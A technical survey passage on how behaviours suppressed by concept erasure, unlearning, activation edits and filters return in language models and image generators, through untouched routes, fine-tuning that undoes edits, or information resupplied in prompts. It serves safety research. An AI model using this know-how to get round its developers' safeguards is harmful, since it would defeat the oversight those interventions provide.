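# How suppressed concepts and capabilities return through other pathways in AI systems

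## Background: interventions, pathways and three ways a suppressed behaviour returns

AI developers often want a trained model to stop doing something it can do. A language model may hold knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and an image generator may be able to copy a living artist's style. An intervention is any change meant to stop a model from expressing such a concept or using such a capability. Most interventions act at one place in the system, such as a group of neurons or the text a user types.

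A pathway is a chain of computation or input through which information about a concept can reach the system's output. Modern AI systems usually contain many pathways, so a behaviour that disappears in testing can come back later. Researchers have seen this happen in both language models and image generators. The behaviour may return through a pathway that the intervention never touched, through the old pathway after someone has repaired it, or because the missing information has arrived from outside.

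### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose "heads" copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feedforward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

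Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream, which does no processing of its own. Information that one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. They worked out the consequences of this additive design on toy models with at most two layers, but large transformers share it.

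Addition also multiplies the routes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show this with a stripped-down model that has two layers, one attention head in each and no feedforward blocks. Write $x$ for the input vector, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the operations of the two heads, and $U$ for the final matrix. The output is then

$$xU + xA_1U + xA_2U + xA_1A_2U.$$

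Each term is a complete route from input to output. One route skips both heads, two pass through a single head, and one passes through both. Deleting the head $A_1$ removes two of the four terms and leaves the other two unchanged. Each further layer of this kind doubles the count, so ten layers give 1,024 routes. In a real model the terms do not separate so cleanly, because feedforward blocks are non-linear and the attention pattern itself depends on the input. Most of the routes will also carry no information about any given concept, but the architecture does not restrict a concept to a single route.

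### Encoders, image generators and information from outside

An encoder is a network that turns an input such as text or an image into vectors that the rest of the system reads. Image generators depend heavily on encoders. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the process for Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. A text encoder, typically CLIP's, converts the prompt into vectors. A second network, the denoiser, starts from random noise in a compressed image format and removes a little at each step. At every step, the denoiser's "cross-attention" layers mix in the text vectors, which is how the prompt influences the image. A decoder then expands the result into a full image.

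Concept erasure, the removal of a chosen concept from such a generator, can target any of these parts. One family of methods retrains the text encoder so that "Van Gogh" produces nearly the same vectors as "artist". Kim and Qi count it as an advantage that developers can move the altered encoder to any other generator that uses CLIP. But changing only the encoder is also a weakness, because the denoiser keeps all its original weights (the numbers set by training) and can still paint the style if suitable vectors reach it some other way. This is more likely in some newer generators, which have several text encoders.

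Language models also take in information while they run, through the context, which is all the text a model receives along with a question. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, describes how developers now connect models to document collections (retrieval-augmented generation) and let them act as agents that browse the web or run commands. Retrieved pages and tool outputs then enter the context too. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's knowledge to include its weights, its context and whatever it can retrieve. On that definition, editing the weights doesn't change the knowledge in the context or in the sources the model can retrieve.

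### Where interventions act

| Place | What a developer does there | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters out documents on a subject | Documents that the filter missed; text that a user supplies later |
| Weights | Trains the model to refuse, or to lose the knowledge (unlearning) | Further training by someone else |
| Activations (the vectors inside a running model) | Deletes or fixes a direction or feature | Other directions; later layers |
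| Encoders | Maps the concept onto something harmless | Another encoder; the rest of the generator |
| Input and output filters | Blocks prompts or answers that a classifier flags | Content that the classifier does not recognise |

None of these is reliable alone. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that training sets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have removed every harmful document. The usual response is defence-in-depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that systems combining safety-trained models with input and output filters are increasingly common. It also says that production systems have so far made little use of interpretability methods, the tools for working out what a model's internal parts do. Experiments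 on activations therefore mostly provide evidence about research techniques, and only indirect evidence about the products people use.

Stacking safeguards helps to the extent that they cover different routes. Two filters that read only English text will both miss a request sent as an image. Some safeguards can be lost in open-weight models, because anyone can download the model, run it without the filters and retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers of these models generally do not document how well their safeguards resist tampering.

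### Two encoders, one concept

Suppose an image generator has two text encoders, A and B. For one prompt, A encodes a concept with strength 0.8 and B with strength 0.6. The generator adds the strengths, and the concept appears in the picture if the total is at least 0.5.

| Encoders left working | Total | Concept appears? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.4 | Yes |
| B only | 0.6 | Yes |
| A only | 0.8 | Yes |
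| Neither | 0 | No |

A researcher who removes one encoder at a time sees no change in either test and would conclude that neither encoder matters, but removing both works. Removing only A brings coverage, the share of possible routes that an intervention blocks, to one half without changing the picture. Halving both strengths works no better than removing one encoder, because the total is still 0.7.

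Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a standard case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so it still breaks if only one is taken away, and a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, make the same point with logic gates. The two encoders form an OR gate, since either is enough to produce the concept. If the threshold were 1.0, they would form an AND gate, because the concept would need both, and removing either one would suppress it. Chen and colleagues prove that removing parts one at a time from a working model recovers AND gates in full but not OR gates. Starting with everything disabled and restoring one part at a time recovers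 OR gates but misses AND gates. In the example, restoring A alone brings the total to 0.8 and restoring B alone brings it to 0.6, so both encoders show up as causes. Chen and colleagues recommend running both procedures. *CLUE* (2025), on unlearning, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on further training of language models, also use both.

It is less certain how often real networks behave like this. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, each with a measurable share. Chen and colleagues did find OR gates in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Cutting one connection into such a gate barely changed the output, and the connections into a gate almost always served the same function. The first result follows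 partly from the method, which labels a connection "OR" when the removal test misses it. The second is more informative because it suggests that the model does have backups.

Recording only whether the concept appeared hid the effects of removing A or B. A researcher who recorded the total would have seen it fall from 1.4 to 0.6 without A and to 0.8 without B. Restoring parts one at a time is still useful, because in some networks the total itself levels off once one cause is present. Testing every combination would remove the uncertainty, but twenty parts have more than a million combinations.

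### Three ways back

A *remaining route* is a pathway that the intervention did not block and that still carries the information. For example, the developer disables encoder A, but the concept keeps appearing because encoder B still supplies 0.6. To show that a remaining route exists, a researcher must keep the intervention in place, leave the weights unchanged and use an input that does not contain the missing information. If the behaviour still appears, a pathway inside the system was still carrying the information. The remedy is to find and block that route too.

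An *undone intervention* is a block that later training or editing removes, so the old pathway works again. Here the developer has edited the weights of both encoders, and the total stays at 0 until someone trains the generator further and A returns to 0.8. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that image generators that had unlearned a concept regained it from only a few images, though much less readily where unlearning had replaced the concept more deeply. For language models, Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

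Models can learn a behaviour from further training, so its return proves little unless the treated model regains it faster than a control model that never had it. Blocking more routes in the same editable weights may also achieve little, because someone who can undo one block can often undo several. More promising remedies are to restrict access to the weights, remove the knowledge more thoroughly or keep it out from the start. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering the original training data protects open-weight models more robustly.

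*Resupply* is the return of missing information from outside the model, through a prompt, a retrieved document or a tool output. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has perfectly unlearned the concept "tiger" but still has "cat", "big" and "striped", which it needs for other animals. If a user describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. This works even after exact unlearning, which yields a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, so better unlearning cannot prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to have limits, because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context.

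Developers sometimes want resupply. Ordinary unlearning can leave a model unable to use a fact even when a user pastes in a document that states it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats this as damage to repair, and its method adds a term to the training objective that rewards correct answers when the forgotten fact is in the context. This seems sensible for a company whose model should answer from up-to-date files, but it would defeat the purpose of unlearning if the forgotten facts were about weapons.

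In practice, the cases can be hard to tell apart. A prompt that brings back a suppressed answer may have supplied the information, or it may have helped the model retrieve information it still had. One check is to give the same prompt to a comparable model that never had the knowledge. If that model answers equally well, the prompt was enough by itself. If it fails, the treated model probably still had something that the intervention missed.

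### Causal handles and complete bottlenecks

A causal handle is a part of the model that, when altered, changes the behaviour. A complete bottleneck is a part, or set of parts, that every route to the behaviour must pass through. Both terms come from *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026), a study of interventions on internal features of language models.

Researchers can easily mistake a causal handle for a bottleneck. Suppose the two encoders from before receive a differently worded prompt, for which A still carries 0.8 but B carries only 0.3. Removing A now makes the concept vanish, so A is a causal handle for that prompt. But the bottleneck is A and B together, because a user whose wording brings B back up to 0.6 would get the concept even with A removed. A researcher who tested only prompts with a weak B would miss this and report a complete success.

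Mueller thinks there is no reason to expect single neurons or attention heads to be bottlenecks, because the number of paths between two distant neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but only if it is taken at every token, since later attention heads can fetch the information from another position. That stream also carries everything else the model is computing, so deleting it would make the model useless as well as remove the unwanted behaviour. A developer would like a bottleneck narrow enough to block without much other damage, but how often one exists is an open question.

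### Access and success rates

Tests of interventions differ in how much the tester knows about the system. Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In many experiments on suppressed behaviour, testers with white-box access can also change activations or weights.

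A black-box test that elicits the behaviour shows that an ordinary user could reach it, but a failed test shows only that the queries tried did not work. White-box tests search harder and so give a better idea of the worst case, but their successes are harder to interpret. If a researcher restores a behaviour by adjusting internal activations, the capability was still usable, but it remains unclear whether any prompt could have produced the same adjustment.

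The usual measure in both settings is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the suppressed behaviour appears. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare these rates when they should not. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, which requires the same kind of goals, the same standard of success and the same rule for combining repeated attempts. The person or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded must also be accurate.

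The measured failure rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of single attempts. In the first, every attempt at a harmful request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, so ten attempts at a request succeed about 65% of the time. In the second, one request in ten always gets through and the rest never do, so the success rate after ten attempts is still 10%. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts, a figure that cannot be compared directly with a rate for single attempts.

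How far a suppressed behaviour has recovered also depends on how often the model showed it before the intervention. A return to 30% of attempts is nearly a full recovery if the original rate was 32%, but if the original rate was 90%, the behaviour is back to only a third of it. The rate just after the intervention matters too, since an intervention that only reduced the behaviour from 32% to 28% had little effect to reverse.

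## Theory: when does blocking one route block them all?

The two-encoder example had only two routes, but a real system has too many to check one at a time. It helps to draw the system as a graph. Each part is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first can pass information about the concept to the second. The information enters at a source and comes out at the output. A complete bottleneck is what graph theorists call a cut, a set that includes at least one node on every path from the source to the output.

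### Cuts and separate routes

Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the size of the smallest cut equals the largest number of separate routes, provided that no arrow runs straight from the source to the output. Two routes are separate if they share no node except the two ends. It is easy to see that a cut needs at least five nodes if there are five separate routes, because disabling one node breaks at most one of them. It is harder to prove that a cut of five nodes always exists when five is the largest number of separate routes.

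In the image generator, encoders A and B both feed the denoiser, so the smallest cut is the denoiser alone. But the generator produces nothing without its denoiser. A weighted version of the theorem takes this damage into account. Suppose that disabling A does 2 units of damage to ordinary use, disabling B does 3 and disabling the denoiser does 100. The least damaging cut is then A and B together, with a total damage of 5. According to the max-flow min-cut theorem, this total equals the largest flow that the network could carry if the weights were the capacities of pipes. Computers can find the least damaging cut quickly even in large graphs, but it is difficult to know which arrows and weights to put in.

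### Many routes, one stream

A transformer with 32 layers has 64 sublayers, and information can go through or skip each one. Each sublayer doubles the number of routes, as in the stripped-down model, so there are $2^{64}$ routes at one token position, or about 18 billion billion. Deleting ten sublayers still leaves $2^{54}$ routes.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted routes this way in image classifiers and tested the effect of deleting some. Their main network had 54 modules with skip connections. Removing any one module without retraining usually made no noticeable difference, whereas removing any layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Even with ten modules removed, the main network's error rate was only around 20% on a ten-class task.

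However, many routes can share a small cut. The residual stream at one layer, taken at every position, is a cut because the stream is the only channel between components, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. After the last attention block, no information moves between positions, so the last token's vector alone is a cut for the next-token prediction.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this by running a small language model on a question about the language of France, replacing its whole stream at one layer with the stream from a question about the capital of Australia, and letting the model continue. It answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they chose, and its output probabilities exactly matched those of the Australian prompt. A second small model gave the same result. As Qasim and colleagues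 point out, this follows from the architecture, so the experiment mainly confirms that the graph has no missing arrow.

A few directions within the stream are not a cut, because later layers might still find the concept in the remaining ones. In one of the models that Qasim and colleagues studied, each stream vector has 2,560 numbers, so deleting ten directions leaves 2,550. It is also unsafe to ignore directions that carry little of the signal. When Qasim and colleagues kept only the strongest half of the dimensions that attention heads use to look up earlier tokens, they retained over 95% of the measured strength, yet at most 15% of the generated tokens still matched the original output. That experiment measured general output quality, not any particular concept, but it shows that weak directions can matter a great deal.

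### The data processing inequality

A cut works because later computation cannot recreate information that never got through. Let $C$ be the concept, $Z$ the vectors at the cut and $Y$ the output. The mutual information $I(C;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $C$. If $Y$ depends on $C$ only through $Z$, then

$$I(C;Y) \le I(C;Z).$$

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, split the information that $Z$ and $Y$ jointly carry about $C$ in two ways, where the bar means "given":

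$$I(C;Z) + I(C;Y \mid Z) = I(C;Y) + I(C;Z \mid Y).$$

Once $Z$ is known, $Y$ adds no information about $C$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. Belrose and colleagues (2023) use this inequality to justify *LEACE*, their method for removing concepts from a model's internal vectors, since the output cannot depend on a concept if the vectors hold no information about it.

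The argument fails if there is a side channel, a second route $S$ by which the concept can reach the output. The limit on $I(C;Y)$ then becomes

$$I(C;Z,S) = I(C;Z) + I(C;S \mid Z).$$

Cleaning $Z$ makes the first term zero but does not guarantee that the second is small. The second can be large even if $S$ on its own also carries no information about the concept.

The standard example uses XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Let the concept be a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first component holds the result of an independent coin toss, and the second holds the XOR of that toss with the concept. The four cases are equally likely:

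| Concept | Component 1 (coin toss) | Component 2 (XOR of concept and toss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If component 2 is 1, the concept is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true for any other value of either component. Each component alone therefore carries zero bits of information about the concept. Together they carry one full bit, because checking whether they match reveals the concept.

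XOR is the reverse of the OR gate formed by the two encoders. A researcher who looks for the concept in each encoder finds it in both, but removing one doesn't stop the concept from appearing. With XOR, the researcher finds the concept in neither part alone, but removing either part destroys it. An audit that uses only one of these tests will miss one of the two arrangements.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the XOR case to warn about data that a hospital might share. If the shared vector is the XOR of a diagnosis and a private fact, anyone who knows the diagnosis can recover the private fact, even though the vector alone reveals nothing about it. When the missing half comes from outside the model in this way, XOR is an example of resupply.

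### A bound on the risk that remains

Real interventions rarely remove all the information, so a developer would want to know how much risk is left. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for image generators in which the developer retrains only the text encoder. The goal of the retraining is to make the vectors for prompts that ask for the concept resemble those for similar prompts that do not.

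The concept risk of a prompt is the probability that it leads to an image showing the concept. Its average is $R_c$ over concept prompts and $R_0$ over concept-free prompts. The bound also depends on how different the encoder's vectors are for the two sets of prompts, which is measured by the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}}$. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a family of yes/no classifiers that operate on those vectors. Each classifier flags some share of the concept prompts and some share of the concept-free prompts, and $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference between the two shares that any classifier in the family achieves. It runs from 0, when no classifier in the family can tell the sets apart, to 2, when one of them separates the sets perfectly.

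The derivation takes three steps.

1. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the frozen generator turns the vectors $z$ into an image showing the concept. Since the generator receives the prompt only as $z$, each concept risk is the average of $h(z)$ over the corresponding prompts.
2. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$. So $R_c$ is the integral of $\Pr[h(z) > t]$ over concept prompts, and $R_0$ is the same integral over concept-free prompts.
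3. For each $t$, the rule "flag $z$ if $h(z) > t$" is a yes/no classifier. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all these rules, the two probabilities differ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}$ at every threshold, and so do their integrals.

The result is

$$R_c \le R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}}.$$

If the risk on concept-free prompts is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.2, the risk on concept prompts is at most $0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11$. With a divergence of 2, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the risk.

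The first step assumes that the retrained encoder is a cut, meaning that everything the generator learns about the prompt passes through it. Suppose the developer aligns encoder A perfectly and leaves encoder B alone. The divergence at A is 0, so a calculation that ignores B would give a risk of 0.01, although B may still deliver the concept every time. The proof still holds if $z$ stands for the vectors of both encoders together, but their joint divergence may be as high as 2. Aligning each encoder separately is not enough either, because in an XOR arrangement each encoder's vectors have the same distribution for both sets of prompts, while the joint distribution differs.

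The bound is also on the average risk over a particular set of prompts. A risk of 0.11 could mean that 11% of the prompts work every time, and an attacker would look for those. The bound does not cover kinds of prompts that the developer never included.

The divergence is hard to measure. Farashah and colleagues, whose retrained encoder also blocked most of the adversarial prompts in their tests, estimate it with a linear classifier trained to separate the two sets. If the classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the estimate is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, so an error rate of 45% gives 0.2. But the true divergence is the maximum over the whole family, so a single classifier can't overestimate it, apart from sampling error. If some non-linear classifier had an error rate of 20% on the same vectors, the divergence would be at least 1.2 and the bound no lower than 0.61. The family must include rules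 based on $h$, which depends on the entire generator, and a linear classifier is very unlikely to capture those. Farashah and colleagues also average the vectors over all the tokens before testing them, which discards detail that the generator receives.

A low score from a linear classifier therefore doesn't rule out a high risk. The risk may also be low despite a high score, since the generator may not use the difference the classifier found. These estimates are useful for comparing two versions of an encoder, but putting them in the formula doesn't give a guarantee.

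### An exact guarantee against linear classifiers

Linear concept erasure has a narrower goal, preventing linear classifiers from predicting a concept, and achieves it exactly. A linear classifier scores a vector by a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant. Belrose and colleagues call a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant prediction would, under any convex loss function, which includes the usual training losses. They prove that this holds if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the concept. A linear classifier's average score for each concept value depends only on the average vector for that value, and under a convex loss, spread around the average score cannot reduce the loss. So if the average vectors are all equal, the classifier can do no better than give every example the same score.

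LEACE equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a vector $x$ with overall average $\mu$, the edited vector is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, $P$ covers a single direction. Of all the edits that achieve guardedness by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, this one makes the smallest mean squared change. Deleting a "steering direction", a common way to alter a language model's behaviour, is a special case. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are identical if the vectors already have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, though real activations seldom meet those conditions.

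In one test, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

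He and colleagues show why a concept can persist when it correlates with something the developer wants to keep. In their example, a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Suppose that a linear score for collapsed lung is on average $D$ higher in patients with the condition, and that tubes make no difference to the average score among patients with the same diagnosis. The average score is then $(0.88-0.11)D = 0.77D$ higher for patients with tubes than for those without, but linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Either $D$ is zero, which makes the score useless for diagnosis, or the second assumption fails and the average score differs between patients with and without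 tubes who have the same diagnosis.

Their experiment supported this. After LEACE, an attacker who had both the edited vectors and the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Testing the vectors alone would not have revealed this, because an attacker using only them did worse than someone guessing from the diagnosis. He and colleagues propose a variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis group, accepting that the vectors will reveal whatever the diagnosis reveals about tubes. They also note that LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit it, so some linear signal may remain in new data.

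### What other classifiers can recover

Data with and without a concept can have the same average and still differ. Suppose a number is always 0 when the concept is absent, and is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability when it is present. Both averages are 0 and no linear classifier can separate the two cases, but squaring the number recovers the concept perfectly.

Even a model whose last step looks linear can do something similar. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. The concept is present in two opposite quadrants and absent in the other two, which is XOR again, so no straight line separates the classes. But a classifier with four categories can learn to predict which quadrant a point is in, and that determines whether the concept is present. The classifier computes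 a linear score for each category, but picking the highest score is a non-linear step. Language models also end by choosing among many possible tokens. For classifiers with only two categories, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the prediction cannot leak the concept, under the simplifying assumption that classifiers output just two levels of confidence.

The vectors still contained the concept, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use, so its return does not violate the data processing inequality. Ravfogel and colleagues use a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only the information that classifiers in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. Further processing can increase $\mathcal{V}$-information, though it can never increase ordinary mutual information. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted version carry the same information for someone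 with unlimited computing power, but most readers can use only the decrypted version.

A transformer's later layers are non-linear, so they can still recover a concept that an edit at one layer has hidden from linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edits in layer order, because each edit changes the vectors that all later layers receive. Scrubbing grammatical categories such as "noun" and "verb" from the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing equally many random directions had no measurable effect. The model evidently depended on linear information about grammar. The result also shows how much damage thorough erasure of a broad concept can do. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can hide a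 concept from all non-linear classifiers without ruining the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### Erasure along the data manifold

Newer methods try to remove what non-linear classifiers can find in practice. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) starts from the idea that the vectors produced by natural inputs lie near a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold. Moving a vector off this region is likely to damage other information it carries. MANCE trains a small neural network to detect the concept, then finds the change to each vector that would most affect the detector. It keeps only the part of that change that runs along the manifold, which it estimates from nearby unedited vectors, and moves the vector a small step in that direction. It repeats this process, training a new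 detector every eight rounds because removing the most obvious signal may expose a fainter one.

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE on 39 combinations of 13 language models and three concepts. After LEACE, a new non-linear detector was still about 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The strongest version of MANCE, which first applies LEACE and another linear edit, reduced this advantage to 1.6 points when they allowed at most one point of damage to a chosen related task, and to zero when they allowed three. These averages cover only the combinations in which the method stayed within the limit, 33 for the one-point limit and 37 for the three-point limit. Steps of similar size without the manifold restriction left an advantage of 6 to 10 points, so the restriction itself seems to help.

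Avitan and colleagues describe these figures as measurements with one type of detector, not as a guarantee. The detector had a single hidden layer of 128 units, making it far smaller than the half of a language model that would normally process the same vectors. A larger detector might find more. The tests also measured only what the detector could find in the middle-layer vectors, not how the models would have behaved after the edit.

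### From the graph to a real network

A graph shows where information could flow, but most of those routes may be unused. In a 110-layer network, Veit and colleagues found that most of the training signal came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. An intervention might therefore block every route that matters even if it is not a cut of the full graph. To establish that, a developer would need to know which routes are active for each input users might send, including inputs nobody has tried.

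A single edit can almost never reduce the information about a concept to zero. If a model gives every prompt a different set of vectors, the vectors identify the prompt and therefore any concept in it. Deleting one direction out of thousands usually leaves the vectors distinct, so the mutual information does not fall at all. The edit may still make the concept much harder for later layers to use, but the data processing inequality does not cover this effect.

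The source of the information also matters. A cut at layer 10 stops information in the prompt from reaching the output, but a model's knowledge is mostly in its weights. A dangerous fact stored in layer 20 can still enter the stream after the cut if enough of the prompt gets through to trigger it. To block stored knowledge, an intervention has to act on the weights or after the last layer that contributes the knowledge.

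Finally, the graph stays fixed only while the weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues suggest building concept scrubbing into training so that a network would learn to work without the concept. They leave open whether the network would instead learn to encode the concept in a non-linear form that scrubbing cannot remove.

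## Experiments that remove or clamp parts of a language model

To find out which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, researchers often ablate a part and see how the model's output changes. Ablating a part means replacing its output with zeros, with its average output or with its output on some other text. If the behaviour survives, either the part contributed little or other parts made up for its loss.

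Comparing two measurements can show whether later parts of a model compensate when an attention head is removed. Every part adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much a head directly raises the score of the correct next token. They can also remove the head, run the rest of the model and measure how far the score falls. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the difference between these two values. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up for the other 0.3.

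### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the best-known case, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Three attention heads, which they named name movers, help copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the other name, and that removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads, the "backup name movers", contribute more once the three are gone. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

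Gong and colleagues checked that these changes kept the answer right by removing the name movers while holding at their original values the outputs of the heads their method had identified as backups. The margin then fell sharply.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for the behaviour, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

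McGrath and colleagues gave their model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer's contribution at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their main example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, which they called the Hydra effect. The late feedforward layers, which often lower the score of the leading token in the intact model, also lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

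Substitutes therefore don't account for all of the 70%. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from feedforward layers that had stopped pushing the answer down. McGrath and colleagues were also puzzled that a model would resist a kind of damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of the network, which would make resistance useful during training.

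### Imperfect repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models running on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Self-repair appeared across model families and sizes, mostly in later layers, but on average it didn't fully restore the head's contribution. It also varied greatly from token to token. Removing the same head sometimes worsened the prediction by nearly the head's whole direct contribution and sometimes improved it.

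Part of the repair came from the rescaling of the stream to a standard size, which a transformer does before turning the stream into scores, regardless of the task. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including other parts' contributions to the right token's score. Rushing and Nanda put this effect at around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. In one small model, they replaced the output of a head with zeros when only the rescaling came after it. This sometimes raised the right token's score even where the head had been adding to it.

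Another part of the repair came from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier heads. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different text. For one head studied closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens.

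Rushing and Nanda observed the "backup" heads moving names on general text during normal operation, so these heads are not dedicated spares. The heads also began to move names when the researchers gave them the version of the stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that several heads can do the same job, and that the later ones contribute little when the stream already contains the result. But Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no text would produce, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the test.

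### Repair or released opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat the opposing neurons as the general case. On their account, later parts of the intact model already oppose an earlier part, and ablating the earlier part removes this opposition rather than causing the later parts to start compensating.

A single deletion cannot test this, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") carried just over half of the verdict. Let $a$ be the activation of a core neuron on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement and $m$ the midpoint between them.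 A dose of $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$m + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a-a').$$

At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0, it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1, it has the partner statement's value.

Any ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose. Overwriting the neuron with a value $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}.$$

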